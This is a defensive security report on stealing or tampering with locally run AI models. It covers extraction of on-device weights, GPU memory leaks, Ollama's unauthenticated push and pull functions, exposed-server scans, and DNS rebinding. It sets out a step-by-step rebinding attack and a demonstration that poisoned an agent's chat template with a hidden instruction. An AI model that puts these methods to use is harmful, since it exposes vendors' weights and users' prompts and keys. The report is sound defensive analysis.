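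Two newer studies produced very different figures. Nayan and colleagues used the same detection tool on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 containing TFLite models.

| Study | Models found | Share stored without encryption | Encrypted models extracted from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Your Weight(s)* | 6,522 | 65% | From 18 of 29 apps |
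| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 | 49%, or 34% when each distinct model counts once | 0 of 10 |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 1,366 | 98% | 19 of 21 |

The 65% comes from the study's counts, 4,254 of 6,522 models, although its text gives 77%. The three studies cover different stores and formats, so they do not establish a trend. *THEMIS* covers only one format, and mostly apps in categories where image recognition is useful. Within their own sample, however, Nayan and colleagues found that the share of models they could extract from app packages rose between 2020 and 2023, although more defences became available.

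Success in extracting encrypted models has depended heavily on the attacker's tools. Nayan and colleagues tried the extraction tool from *Mind Your Weight(s)* on ten models, and it failed on all of them. Some apps blocked the tool, and others never started their machine-learning function. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. When the *THEMIS* researchers applied the older method to their 21 encrypted models, it worked on seven. They then added a step to recover information missing from the extracted models, such as descriptions of their inputs and outputs, and the total rose to 19.

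DeMistify, the tool that extracted and reused models from phone apps, automates even more of the work. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), it generates scripts to control each app and can bypass licence checks. An app that resists current tools may therefore be vulnerable to later ones, and the vendor cannot add protection to copies people have already downloaded.

Most of the models in *THEMIS* were under 30 megabytes. Huang, Zheng and colleagues note that research on the security of phone models has focused on images, and they list generative models as future work. The success rates may therefore differ for language models, although a block of several gigabytes is hard to hide in memory.

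### Obfuscation and unusual formats

A vendor can also obfuscate the model, which means changing how software stores or runs it so that the model is harder to understand but gives the same answers. An obfuscation tool might rename the model's parts, add layers that have no effect, or turn the whole model into program code so there is no separate model file to find.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that one such tool, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that an attack could recover from 98.76% to 52.52%, but increased memory use by 28.1%. For a 4-gigabyte language model, the same increase would be more than 1 gigabyte, which is a lot on a phone. Turning a model into code doesn't fully protect its weights either. A tool called REDLC can turn some kinds of compiled model back into an ordinary one, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that it succeeded with 92.6% of 244 real models.

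Another approach, MMGuard, alters a model so that it gives useful answers only inside the right app. The app supplies a secret key that the altered model needs, and checks at startup that nobody has changed the model. This worked automatically for 37 of 43 apps and added an average of about 0.4 seconds to startup time. However, the check runs on the user's own device, so the user can study and change it.

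Obfuscation is limited because the app must still calculate the right answers, so everything needed to do so has to come together on the device at some point. Huang, Zheng and colleagues also point out this limit, but they describe custom encryption and unusual model software as a real obstacle to theft, because existing tools may not recognise either. Obfuscation can be worth the effort for a vendor whose model will be outdated in a year, but it is of little use for a model that contains personal information, which may stay sensitive for decades.

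### Weights left behind in GPU memory

Most of these attacks read a process's main memory. If the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), some of its weights also pass through the GPU's local memory, a small, fast store for the numbers the GPU is working on. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw they named LeftoverLocals: several manufacturers' GPUs did not clear this memory before another program used it.

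In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers. One program filled the GPU's local memory with a known number, and a second program then looked for that number. The second program found it on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google later observed the flaw on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected.

An attacker needed a program on the same machine that could run calculations on the GPU, which usually requires no special rights. A separate service account offered no protection, because the leak crossed the boundaries between accounts and even between containers, which developers use to isolate programs.

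Sorensen and Khlaaf tested the attack on llama.cpp, running a model with 7 billion weights on a large AMD graphics card. They estimated that an attacker could collect around 80 megabytes of weights while the model processed a request. The model took up more than 4 gigabytes, so this was at most about 2% of it. An attacker could recognise a published model from that much data but would need far more to copy a secret one. An adapter is much smaller, so a leak of this size could in principle expose a larger share of it, though they did not test this.

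The leak was a greater danger to the user's conversations than to the model's weights. After identifying the published model, the attacker could download its weights and combine them with numbers left over from the model's final step. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this method to reconstruct most of the text the model was writing for another user.

Websites could not do the same in the researchers' tests. WebGPU, which lets web pages run calculations on the GPU, clears local memory before a page can use it, so their test page read only zeros. On phones, the attack did not work from the background. It worked only when the malicious app ran side by side with the other app, or when someone switched quickly between the two.

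Manufacturers can fix the flaw by clearing local memory after each GPU task, before any other task can start. One AMD driver for Linux already cleared the memory, but as a separate task, so an attacker's program could run between the original task and the clearing. By February 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes for its A17 and M3 chips, although a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still appeared vulnerable in a test that January. Qualcomm had released a fix for some devices and Imagination had updated its software, while AMD was still investigating.

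Developers can protect their own programs by overwriting local memory at the end of every GPU task. This slows the program down, and it is hard to do thoroughly because much of the GPU code in AI software is in third-party libraries. For most users, the practical defence is to install the GPU manufacturer's current drivers and firmware.

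## Closing the local interface to other programs and other machines

File permissions can stop a program from opening the weights, but they don't stop a local model server from sending the weights somewhere at that program's request. The server has to be able to read the file, and its local interface lets other software direct it. A developer therefore has to decide which programs and machines may connect and which functions each may use.

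### What Ollama's interface offers besides chat

Chat is one of about a dozen functions in Ollama's interface. Ollama's *API*, a reference document for developers, also lists functions for managing models. Some of them make the server download models from an online store, called a registry, or upload models to it.

| Function | Normal purpose | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Generate, chat | Answer a prompt | Free use of the model; collecting answers to train a surrogate |
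| List, show | Give the names, sizes and details of the installed models | Finding a model worth stealing |
| Create, copy | Make a new model from an existing one or an uploaded file, or duplicate one under a new name | Replacing a model with an altered version |
| Delete | Remove a model | Destroying the only copy of a private fine-tune |
| Pull | Download a model from a registry | Installing a malicious model |
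| Push | Upload a model to a registry | Sending the weights out |

Users have to sign in to push a model to Ollama's own library, and the server then identifies itself with a private key stored on the machine. This doesn't protect the weights, because the caller can choose a different destination. According to *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*, a report by Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, Ollama takes the destination of both pulls and pushes from the model name in the request. Ollama also documents an option for pushing over insecure connections, so the receiving machine doesn't need a valid security certificate.

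Suppose a malicious game runs on a Linux computer where Ollama has its own account and only that account can read the models. If the game tries to open the weight file, the operating system blocks it. But if the game sends Ollama a request to push the model to an attacker's registry, Ollama opens the file with its own rights and uploads it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with more rights uses them on behalf of a program with fewer. Uploading a 4-gigabyte model would take about 27 minutes at 20 megabits a second, or about half a minute at 1 gigabit a second.

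### Who can reach the port

When a program starts accepting connections, it tells the operating system which of the machine's addresses to accept them on, which is called binding. Ollama binds to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, by default. Setting OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 makes the server accept connections on every IPv4 address the machine has, including its Wi-Fi and wired addresses. People often choose this value to use the model from another machine, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), a report from LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for exposed systems.

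Who can reach an exposed interface depends on the network. A home router normally blocks incoming connections from the internet, but every phone, guest laptop and television on the home Wi-Fi can use the model and all the management functions. A rented server usually has a public address, so anyone on the internet can connect unless a firewall stops them. A third of the open servers that LeakIX found were at four hosting companies.

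Docker, a tool for running software in isolated containers, can expose Ollama's port to other machines even if the user never changes Ollama's settings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, warns that the example command in Ollama's documentation does this. Blocking the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help, because Docker routes traffic around it. The user has to tell Docker to publish the port only at 127.0.0.1. In Docker versions before 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network could still get through, so users of those versions also have to update.

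*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the security company Cyera, states that Ollama accepts connections on all interfaces by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation. Docker may explain the disagreement, since Cyera's description fits a typical Docker installation but not one without Docker.

A server bound to loopback can still be reached from the internet through a tunnel. Ollama's documentation gives examples for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, services that give a local port an internet address. The tunnel program runs on the user's machine and passes requests to the loopback address, so they reach Ollama as if they came from a local application. Cornelißen points out that the examples don't include a login and that users have to add one themselves. To find out whether their server is open, users need to test it from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection, and check any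 tunnels and IPv6 addresses too.

Binding Ollama beyond loopback can also weaken its checks on requests from web pages. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports this problem in one NVIDIA product.

### What scans of open servers show

On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet for open AI servers and examined their lists of models. Cornelißen reports that the scan found 7,675 open Ollama servers, and that 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs of outside access.

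The signs were mostly model names, because any model a stranger downloads or creates on a server appears in that server's model list. On 3,091 servers, Rapid7 found what looked like markers, some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address, and on 1,721, from a temporary tunnel or a throwaway registry. Some servers had several of these traces. A few markers dated from June, so nobody had removed them in five months.

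A server that downloads a model from a stranger's machine accepts management commands from outside and can connect to a destination the stranger chose. Uploading weights to that stranger requires the same access, so the scan suggests that weights could have been stolen from many of these servers.

Rapid7's findings do not show that anyone stole weights. Rapid7 only read information and did not establish whether any attack or data theft had succeeded, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*. Rapid7 also warned that counts of exposed servers should exclude likely decoys, which researchers set up to attract and study attackers. A server's list of models can look the same after a theft, because uploading a model elsewhere leaves the original in place and an intruder can delete any entries they added. Many of the models were probably public.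 LeakIX, which found 12,269 open Ollama servers in February, reports that some held proprietary fine-tuned models, but it describes no case of anyone copying one.

Decoys give a better idea of what intruders do. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026), Lenhard describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama and two similar products. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models were available. Another 5.8% used the model without permission, and 0.7%, or about 3,000 requests, tried to tamper with models or administrative functions. Some senders tried to replace the model with another, which on a real server could let them control the answers users receive. Lenhard mentions no theft of weights.

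Zenity Labs also ran decoy servers, and *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used them between March and May 2026 to run AI hacking tools at someone else's expense. Zenity separately recorded a few dozen requests, from three addresses, that tested whether Ollama's pull function would connect to a machine of the sender's choice, as well as similar tests of the push function.

So most intruders seem to want free use of a model. But this is weak evidence about targeted theft, because a competitor who wants one company's fine-tuned model has no reason to visit a decoy.

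The problem extends beyond Ollama. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, which scans the whole public internet, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. This total includes automation tools and databases that may hold no weights. Estimates for Ollama alone range from 7,675 (Rapid7) to about 300,000 (Cyera), with TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* giving roughly 175,000. Part of the difference probably comes from method, since a one-day scan finds fewer servers than a count of addresses collected over months. The figures can't show whether the number of open Ollama servers is rising or falling.

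### Flaws in the server itself

Settings determine which requests a server should accept, but a flaw in its code can let an attacker get around them. Memory-safety flaws are a common example. A model file includes the size of each of its weight tables, and if the server doesn't check that size against the actual data, it may read or write past the end of the memory it reserved. Reading too far can reveal other information in the server's memory, such as another user's prompt. If the server writes too far, it can overwrite data that controls what the program does next, which sometimes lets an attacker run their own code.

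The memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp that Underhill reported in August 2026 may also affect Ollama, which uses llama.cpp code to run models.

A server that accepts only local connections, requires a token, runs under its own account and has no push function can still expose the weights if it has a flaw that lets an attacker run code. If a malicious program on the same machine can trigger the flaw before the server checks the token, the attacker's code runs with the server's rights and can read the weights directly. If the flaw is in the code that reads model files, the attacker may not even need to connect, because persuading the user to download and load a malicious model can be enough.

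In May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw of this kind in Ollama's own code. An attacker could exploit it by uploading a model file that gave a false size for one of its tables and telling Ollama to create a quantised version. Ollama then read past the end of the data and copied nearby memory into the new model, which the attacker could send to their own server with the push function. The stolen memory could include prompts, API keys and the hidden instructions that developers give a model. Red Hat's security entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-7482*, notes that neither the create nor the push function required authentication. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1. Blocking those two functions would have prevented the attack on older versions.

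Fixes only help people who install them. In February 2026, LeakIX estimated that about 1,000 of the open servers it found were still vulnerable to Probllama, a 2024 flaw in Ollama's pull function that let a hostile registry write files outside the model folder and from there take over the server. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, but the user has to restart it to apply them. On Linux, someone has to rerun the installer.

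### Choosing the restrictions

The main restrictions work against different attackers, and some make the model harder to use. None stops a device owner with administrator rights.

| Measure | Other machines | Programs under other accounts | Programs under the user's account | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback only | Can't connect directly | No effect | No effect | The user can't reach the model from a phone or second computer |
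| Access token | Blocked without the token | Blocked if they can't read the token | Little effect | Every application needs the token |
| Unix socket or named pipe | Blocked, if pipes refuse remote connections | Allowed or blocked by account | Little effect unless the system can verify the program | Applications written for a network port need changes |
| Chat allowed, model management restricted | Can send prompts but not order an upload | Same | Same | Applications can't install models for the user |
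| Separate account with few rights | Limits the damage from a server flaw | Same; also can't open the file | Same; also can't open the file | More complicated installation |
| Outbound network limits | Uploads to unapproved destinations fail | Same | Same, if the limits cover loopback | Downloads and cloud models need exceptions |

### Access tokens and proxies

An access token is a secret string that an application includes with each request. Ollama's local server doesn't check for one. Ollama's setup instructions for some applications include an API key marked "required but ignored", because the application's software expects a key but the server accepts any value. A user who enters a long random key could easily think it protects the server.

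People have asked for authentication in Ollama since October 2023, according to LeakIX. Ollama's maintainers instead recommend a proxy, a separate program that checks each request and forwards the permitted ones. They argue that users need many kinds of authentication and that Ollama should focus on running models. In September 2024, they turned down a contributor's working code for a password check.

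LeakIX replies that hardly anyone sets up a proxy, and it compares Ollama to Redis and MongoDB, two database programs that tightened their defaults after attackers compromised thousands of installations. In another survey, only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints required an HTTP login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*), which supports the claim about proxies. The comparison with databases is less convincing, because LeakIX says Redis and MongoDB accepted outside connections by default, whereas an ordinary Ollama installation does not. Still, Ollama's default doesn't block other programs on the same machine, and a built-in token would at least stop those running under other accounts.

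A local program can bypass the proxy if Ollama still accepts direct connections on port 11434. On Linux, an administrator can prevent this with a firewall rule that lets only the proxy's account connect to that port.

The proxy can also become a target, especially if it stores keys for other services. Gund and Maniath's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and models, and collected credentials.

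### Why a token does little under the same account

Suppose a server requires a token and the user's note-taking application keeps it in a settings file. On a desktop computer, a malicious game running under the same account can normally open that file, copy the token and send requests that the server can't distinguish from the note-taking application's. Putting the token in an environment variable, a setting that the system passes to a program when it starts, often doesn't help, because other programs under the account may be able to read it.

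As with decryption keys, putting the token in the operating system's key store helps on macOS but does little on Windows by default. Even on macOS, the game might start the real application and control it, if the application accepts commands from other programs.

The token is still worth having because strict file permissions keep programs under other accounts from reading it, and machines elsewhere on the network have no access to the file.

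### Channels that identify the caller

A Unix socket is a channel between programs on the same machine that appears as a file, so file permissions can control which accounts may use it. When a program connects, the server can get the program's account from the operating system, and on Linux also its process number. The program can't simply make up this information, and the check doesn't rely on a secret that could be stolen. Other machines and ordinary web pages can't connect to the socket. Windows has a similar channel called a named pipe, but named pipes can also work over a network, so the server has to refuse remote connections.

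Identifying the account is not enough if the malicious program runs under the same account as the user's real applications. The process number helps a little, because the server can look up which program it belongs to. But on Windows, a program can often insert code into another program under the same account and make requests from inside it. Among desktop systems, macOS has the strongest version of this check. A service can verify the developer's digital signature on the calling application, and macOS makes it hard to insert code into applications that use Apple's stricter protections. A developer who supplies both the application and the server can use these checks fairly easily, but a general-purpose server like Ollama has to accept applications from many developers, so someone would have to maintain a list of approved ones.

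### Separating chat from model management

A note-taking application needs to send prompts and perhaps see which models are available, but it doesn't need to upload a model. A server can therefore give ordinary applications a channel for prompts and restrict creating, copying, deleting, pulling and pushing models to a separate channel that only an administrator can use.

This is probably the most useful restriction against programs under the user's account, provided that the server runs under a separate account. The malicious game could still use the model and collect its answers, but it couldn't open the weight file or make the server send it. With Ollama, a proxy that forwards only the permitted functions can provide this separation, as long as local programs can't bypass the proxy. The proxy should list the functions it allows instead of those it blocks, so that a new function in a later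 version doesn't become available by accident.

A vendor that writes its own server can leave out the push function, which uploads the model from the customer's machine. Few products that ship a finished model need it.

### Limiting what the server can do

If the server runs under a separate account with few rights, an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can't read the user's documents or install software for the whole machine. Docker installations often lose much of this protection. LeakIX notes that Ollama usually runs there as root, with full administrative rights inside the container.

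The weights remain exposed to such an attacker because the server's account must be able to read them. A vendor can reduce the danger by splitting the server into two processes. One downloads models and has network access, while the other loads the weights and answers prompts without internet access. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the model software could then read the weights but not send them directly over the internet.

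Even if one process does everything, a firewall can limit its connections. Zenity Labs recommends blocking outbound traffic by default, and Cornelißen advises allowing only the registries the server needs. On Linux, a firewall rule can apply only to the server's account, leaving the user's browser unaffected. Turning off Ollama's cloud features also reduces the server's need to connect to the internet, but the user loses cloud models and web search.

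Weights can still leave the machine despite limits on outbound connections. If the rules allow uploads to a public registry, an attacker who has taken control of the server may be able to send the weights to their own account there. A local program can also tell the server to push a model to a loopback address, receive the file there and send it out over its own internet connection. Blocking all new loopback connections from the server's account would prevent this, but may break a server whose own processes communicate that way. If a server rarely needs new models, an administrator can allow it internet access only while installing them.

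## Stopping websites from reaching the local interface

Binding a local model server to the loopback address blocks connections from other machines but not from websites, because a web page's code runs in the browser on the user's own machine. When a page requests something from 127.0.0.1, the browser connects to that same machine, and the server receives the request as it would one from any other local program. Chao, a Chromium developer who works on restricting such requests, describes the browser as a "confused deputy". The term also fits a model server that uploads weights when a malicious program tells it to. A website can get the weights only if the browser lets its request through and the server carries it out.

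### What CORS blocks

The same-origin policy stops a page from reading another origin's data, but the page can still send requests to that origin. Web pages have always been able to load images from other sites and submit forms to them. A server can use cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), a set of HTTP headers, to let pages from other origins read its replies. CORS also requires the browser to check with the server before sending certain kinds of request.

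The browser sends a request without checking with the server first if an ordinary image or form could have produced it. Such a request must use GET, HEAD or POST, the page can't add unusual headers, and any contents must be labelled as plain text or one of the two standard form formats. Before sending anything else, such as a DELETE request or a POST labelled as JSON (the text format most programming interfaces use), the browser sends a short enquiry called a preflight, which contains the page's origin and the kind of request that would follow. The browser sends the real request only if the server's reply allows it.

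However, the page chooses the label on its request. If a server treats every request as JSON whatever the label, a malicious page can write a command in JSON, label it plain text and send it by POST without a preflight. The server carries out the command, and the browser withholds only the reply. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. If the command is to upload a model to the attacker's machine, the attacker gets the weights without needing the reply.

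To prevent this, the server has to reject requests from origins it doesn't recognise. Browsers add an Origin header to cross-origin POST requests, and the page can't change it. Ollama compares this header with a list of allowed origins, as Itach and Luz (2026) explain in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*. Ollama accepts requests that have no Origin header, which are usually GET requests. A page could use a GET request to make Ollama list its models, but it couldn't read the list. Creating, deleting, pulling or pushing models requires a POST or DELETE request.

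*oh llama* (2025), a pseudonymous blog post, claimed that Ollama was open to cross-site request forgery and that its developers had not responded. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't fit how Itach and Luz described the check a year later. Developers who rely on the check should still test it on the version they ship.

By default, Ollama's list of allowed origins mainly covers pages that the machine itself serves. To use Ollama from a chat application on a website, the user has to add that site's origin, and the quickest way to stop the error messages is to enter an asterisk, which allows every origin. Any page the user visits can then pass the preflight, send any command and read the replies. It can find out which models are installed, collect answers to train a surrogate, and have Ollama upload a model. Entering the chat application's exact origin instead of the asterisk avoids giving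 every page this access.

### How DNS rebinding gets around CORS

The domain name system (DNS) translates a site's name into a numerical address. That address is not part of the site's origin, and DNS rebinding exploits this gap. Against Ollama, it works as follows:

1. The attacker registers a domain and runs the DNS server that answers for it. At first, the name leads to the attacker's own web server.
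2. The user's browser loads a page from that name on Ollama's port, 11434. A link or a hidden frame in another page is enough to bring the browser there.
3. The attacker's DNS server changes its answer to 127.0.0.1.
4. The page's code sends another request to the same name and port. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ollama on the user's machine.
5. The scheme, name and port have not changed, so the browser treats Ollama's reply as the site's own data and lets the page read it.

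After rebinding, the browser treats the page and the local server as the same origin, so CORS doesn't restrict the page's requests. The page can use any method and any label without a preflight. The server's own origin check can also fail. Ollama accepts a request if its Origin header matches its Host header, which contains the name the browser used to reach the server. A match normally means that a page is contacting the server it came from. After rebinding, both headers contain the attacker's domain, so the request passes the check.

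The attacker doesn't need access to the user's network or DNS settings.

### The 2024 flaw in Ollama

*Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024) describes a DNS rebinding flaw that the security company NCC Group found in Ollama. The flaw, CVE-2024-28224, affects versions before 0.1.29. A malicious web page could use all of Ollama's functions, even if Ollama accepted only local connections. Rebinding could take as little as three seconds after the browser connected to the attacker's server.

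NCC Group demonstrated an attack in which a web page stole a file through Ollama. The page made Ollama create a new model from Llama 2 with a text file from the disk attached, then push it to a server that the researchers controlled. A push uploads everything that belongs to a model, including its weights, so the attack could have copied the full model. To save bandwidth, however, the researchers programmed their server to reply that it already had the several gigabytes of model data. The server identified this data by known hashes (short fingerprints calculated from the data). Ollama then sent the text file without the weights.

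The researchers could skip uploading the weights because Llama 2 was a published model whose hashes they knew. An attacker seeking a private model would upload the weights too and receive the whole model. The demonstration is strong evidence that a website could have stolen weights this way, although the researchers didn't test whether an upload of several gigabytes would finish.

A developer who checks only the public record of the flaw could easily conclude that it had nothing to do with weights. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-28224* (2024) lists chatting with a model, deleting one and overloading the machine as possible results, and includes a severity score of 6.6 out of 10 with a low rating for loss of confidentiality. NCC Group, however, rated the risk as high because of the data theft.

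Doussot also points out that the attack doesn't require a person to be using the browser. Some servers collect text from websites with browsers that run without a window, and a hostile page could attack an Ollama installation on such a server in the same way.

Ollama's developers added a fix to the program's public code on 8 March 2024, the day NCC Group reported the flaw, and released it in version 0.1.29 six days later. NCC Group waited until 8 April to publish its findings so that users had time to update.

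### Whether a website has time to steal a model

Uploading a 4-gigabyte model takes about 27 minutes on a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. Few people spend that long on an unfamiliar page, so the attack would often fail if the page itself had to upload the model.

In NCC Group's attack, the page only sends a few short commands and the local server does the upload. If the server keeps uploading after the page closes, a visit of several seconds is enough, and the user may notice only a slow connection for the next half hour. If the server stops an upload when the program that requested it disconnects, the page has to stay open for the full 27 minutes. Neither Doussot nor Itach and Luz report testing which of these Ollama does. Stopping the upload on disconnection is a simple precaution for developers who write their own server, but it isn't enough on its own because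 many people leave browser tabs open all day.

A 160-megabyte adapter, the size of one for Apple's on-device model, would take 64 seconds on the same connection. The 42-gigabyte version of Llama 3 would take more than four and a half hours. If a company has trained a secret adapter for a published model and the server stores the two separately, an attacker could use NCC Group's bandwidth trick to skip the published model and take only the adapter.

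### The 2026 flaw in NemoClaw

Ollama fixed the 2024 flaw by checking the Host header and rejecting requests meant for names that don't belong to the local machine. In August 2026, Itach and Luz of Oasis Security showed that NVIDIA's NemoClaw had accidentally switched this protection off (CVE-2026-65105).

NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, an AI agent, inside a sandbox built from Docker containers. The agent can use a model in Ollama, which runs outside the sandbox. Programs in a container can't normally reach the host's loopback address, so NemoClaw bound Ollama to all network interfaces (0.0.0.0), but the installer told users that Ollama was on "localhost:11434".

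Ollama checks the Host header only when it is bound to a loopback address, probably because other machines may reach an open server under many different names, and a fixed list would block some of them. With NemoClaw's setting, only the origin check remained, which DNS rebinding bypasses.

In the demonstration, a page read Ollama's version, the list of installed models, and the machine's name and public key. It then changed the model's chat template, which Ollama uses to turn a conversation into the text that the model processes. The altered template added a hidden instruction to every conversation. When the researchers gave the agent the same prompt as before, its answer contained the marker they had planted. An instruction in the model's built-in system prompt would not have worked, because OpenClaw sends its own system prompt in its place.

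Itach and Luz did not upload any weights, but they list the push function among those the page could reach and describe it as a way to push models to Ollama's online library under the victim's account. Zenity Labs found that Ollama takes the destination from the model's name, so a push to the attacker's own registry would probably have worked too. In The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), Luz says the team tested the full attack on macOS with Firefox. Nobody had reported a real attack when the research came out on 25 August.

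SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) quotes security executive Randolph Barr as saying that rebinding is more than a decade old but that its use against an unauthenticated local model server is new. NCC Group had done the same to Ollama two years earlier. The new part was that another company's installer could undo the fix with a single setting.

NVIDIA published an advisory the same day, with a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Its account of the flaw, listed in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026), describes an attacker on a nearby network who reaches the model without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The score assumes no effect on data integrity. This account fits the other problem with NemoClaw's setting, that any device on the same network could connect directly. Unlike the researchers' account, it leaves out the website and the altered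 model.

The sources also disagree about which version is safe:

- NVIDIA lists versions up to 0.0.25 on Linux as affected, but also associates the fix with 0.0.25. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) therefore advises administrators to confirm that their copy contains the specific code change.
- Luz gives 0.0.35 as the version that fixed macOS and Linux. On Windows, he said, NVIDIA had only added a warning.
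- NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, in the edition for version 0.0.31, already describes the safer design, with Ollama on the loopback address behind a proxy that requires a token. At least part of the repair therefore seems to be older than 0.0.35.

In the 0.0.35 edition of the documentation, NVIDIA's installer still used 0.0.0.0 on Windows. In NVIDIA's later *Set Up Ollama* documentation, Ollama stays on the loopback address on Windows too. Before NemoClaw uses an Ollama server on Windows, it now sends a request with an untrusted Host header and continues only if Ollama rejects it. This check is a good model for other installers because it tests the protection itself and would also catch a setting that someone changed later.

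### Defences in the server

A server that uses a Unix socket instead of a network port avoids these attacks, since ordinary web pages can't connect to one. Servers that need a port can combine several checks. None of these measures stops the device owner from copying the weights without going through the interface.

| Measure | Ordinary request from a website | DNS rebinding | Another program on the machine |
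|---|---|---|---|
| Host header check | No effect | Blocked | No effect; a program can send any Host header |
| Origin check with a fixed list | Blocked if the request has an Origin header | Blocked, unless the server also accepts an Origin that matches the Host | No effect; a program can send any Origin header |
| Access token | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked under other accounts if they can't read the token |
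| TLS | Little effect | Blocked | No effect |
| Browser permission prompt | Blocked unless the user allows it | Same | No effect |

A local server can detect DNS rebinding by checking the Host header of each request. The browser fills in this header from the URL it is requesting, and the page can't alter it, so after rebinding the header still contains the attacker's domain. Doussot recommends accepting only "localhost" and the numerical loopback addresses, each with the correct port.

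Ollama's looser list also accepts the machine's own name and any name ending in .localhost, .local or .internal. An attacker can't register these names on the public internet, but on many networks any device can answer lookups for .local names. The strict list is therefore safer where it is practical.

A Host check doesn't stop ordinary forged requests, because a page that sends its request directly to 127.0.0.1:11434 produces a correct Host header. The server has to rely on the origin instead. Software in front of the server can also defeat the check. Ollama's examples for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel configure the tunnel to replace the Host header with "localhost:11434". The tunnel wouldn't work otherwise, but the replacement makes every request from the internet look local.

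The server should compare each request's Origin header with a fixed list and refuse to act if there is no match. Leaving the CORS headers out of the reply is not enough, because by then the server has already carried out the command. Functions that change or send anything should never accept GET requests, which often arrive without an Origin header. CORS also doesn't apply to WebSockets (connections that stay open for messages in both directions), so any page can open one unless the server checks the origin or the browser blocks it.

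If the list of trusted origins allows every page from "localhost", a flaw in any other program that serves web pages on the machine can give an attacker a trusted origin.

**Authentication.** An access token protects against websites much better than against programs running under the user's account, because a web page can't read the file or key store that holds the token. Rebinding doesn't help the attacker either, because browsers store cookies and saved logins by host name and don't send the ones for localhost with requests to the attacker's domain.

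NemoClaw's proxy generates a random 24-byte token, which is far too long to guess, and keeps it in a file that only the user's account can read. It requires the token for every function, even listing the models. Without that requirement, a web page could list the models and find out which were worth stealing.

A token doesn't protect the server if an attacker's page can read it. Some local servers include a web interface on the same port and write the token into the page so that the interface works without a login. After rebinding, an attacker's page can request that interface and read the token. The server should therefore check the Host header before it returns anything. Logins that use cookies have a different weakness, since the browser may attach the cookie to a forged request sent straight to 127.0.0.1. Requiring the token in a header that the page has to add avoids this.

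**TLS**, the encryption behind https addresses, also stops rebinding. When the browser connects to an https address, the server has to present a certificate for that name. A local server has no certificate for the attacker's domain, so the browser drops the connection before sending the request. Doussot recommends TLS for local services "if possible", but public certificate authorities don't issue certificates for "localhost", so the installer has to create one on each machine and get the browser and other applications to trust it. If a vendor instead ships the same certificate and private key with every copy, anyone who has the software can get the key. TLS also doesn't stop a page from contacting the server under its correct name, or protect a second port that still accepts unencrypted connections.

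Some routers and DNS services remove local addresses from the answers they receive for public names, which interrupts rebinding at the third step. Doussot advises against relying on this as the main defence. The vendor of a local model also does not control its users' DNS services.

### Permission prompts in browsers

Browser makers have tried to solve the problem for all local software at once. Google's earlier attempt, Private Network Access, extended the preflight so that a public page could contact a more private address only after the browser had received permission from the local server. This relied on the makers of routers, printers and local programs to make their products respond correctly. APNIC's *State of DNS rebinding in 2023* (2023) described two potential ways around it.

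In August 2024, the security company Oligo reported another gap, which it called "0.0.0.0 Day". The address 0.0.0.0 has no proper meaning as a destination for requests, but macOS and Linux treat it as the machine itself. Browsers let public pages send requests to it, and Chrome's restrictions did not cover it because it was not on the list of private addresses. A page could therefore reach local services without rebinding. Windows was not affected. Apple and Google responded by blocking the address in their browsers. A server with Doussot's strict Host list would have rejected these requests because their Host header contains 0.0.0.0.

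Google has since replaced Private Network Access with Local Network Access. WICG's draft specification, *Local Network Access*, sorts all addresses into public, local and loopback. A website needs the user's permission to make a request from a more public group to a more private one.

#### Chrome

Chrome has shown the permission prompt since version 142, according to Chromestatus's *Intent to Extend Experiment*. Version 145 split the permission in two, one for other devices on the network and one for the loopback address, so a user can let a site find a printer without giving it access to programs on the computer.

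The prompt also works against rebinding. Chrome goes by the address that a name resolves to, as its developers (2025) explain. Chromium's *Check Local Network Access permission in URLLoader::OnConnected()*, the note on a change to the browser's code, describes running the check once the browser has connected and knows the real address. If the attacker's domain now leads to 127.0.0.1, Chrome treats the request as one from a public page to the loopback address.

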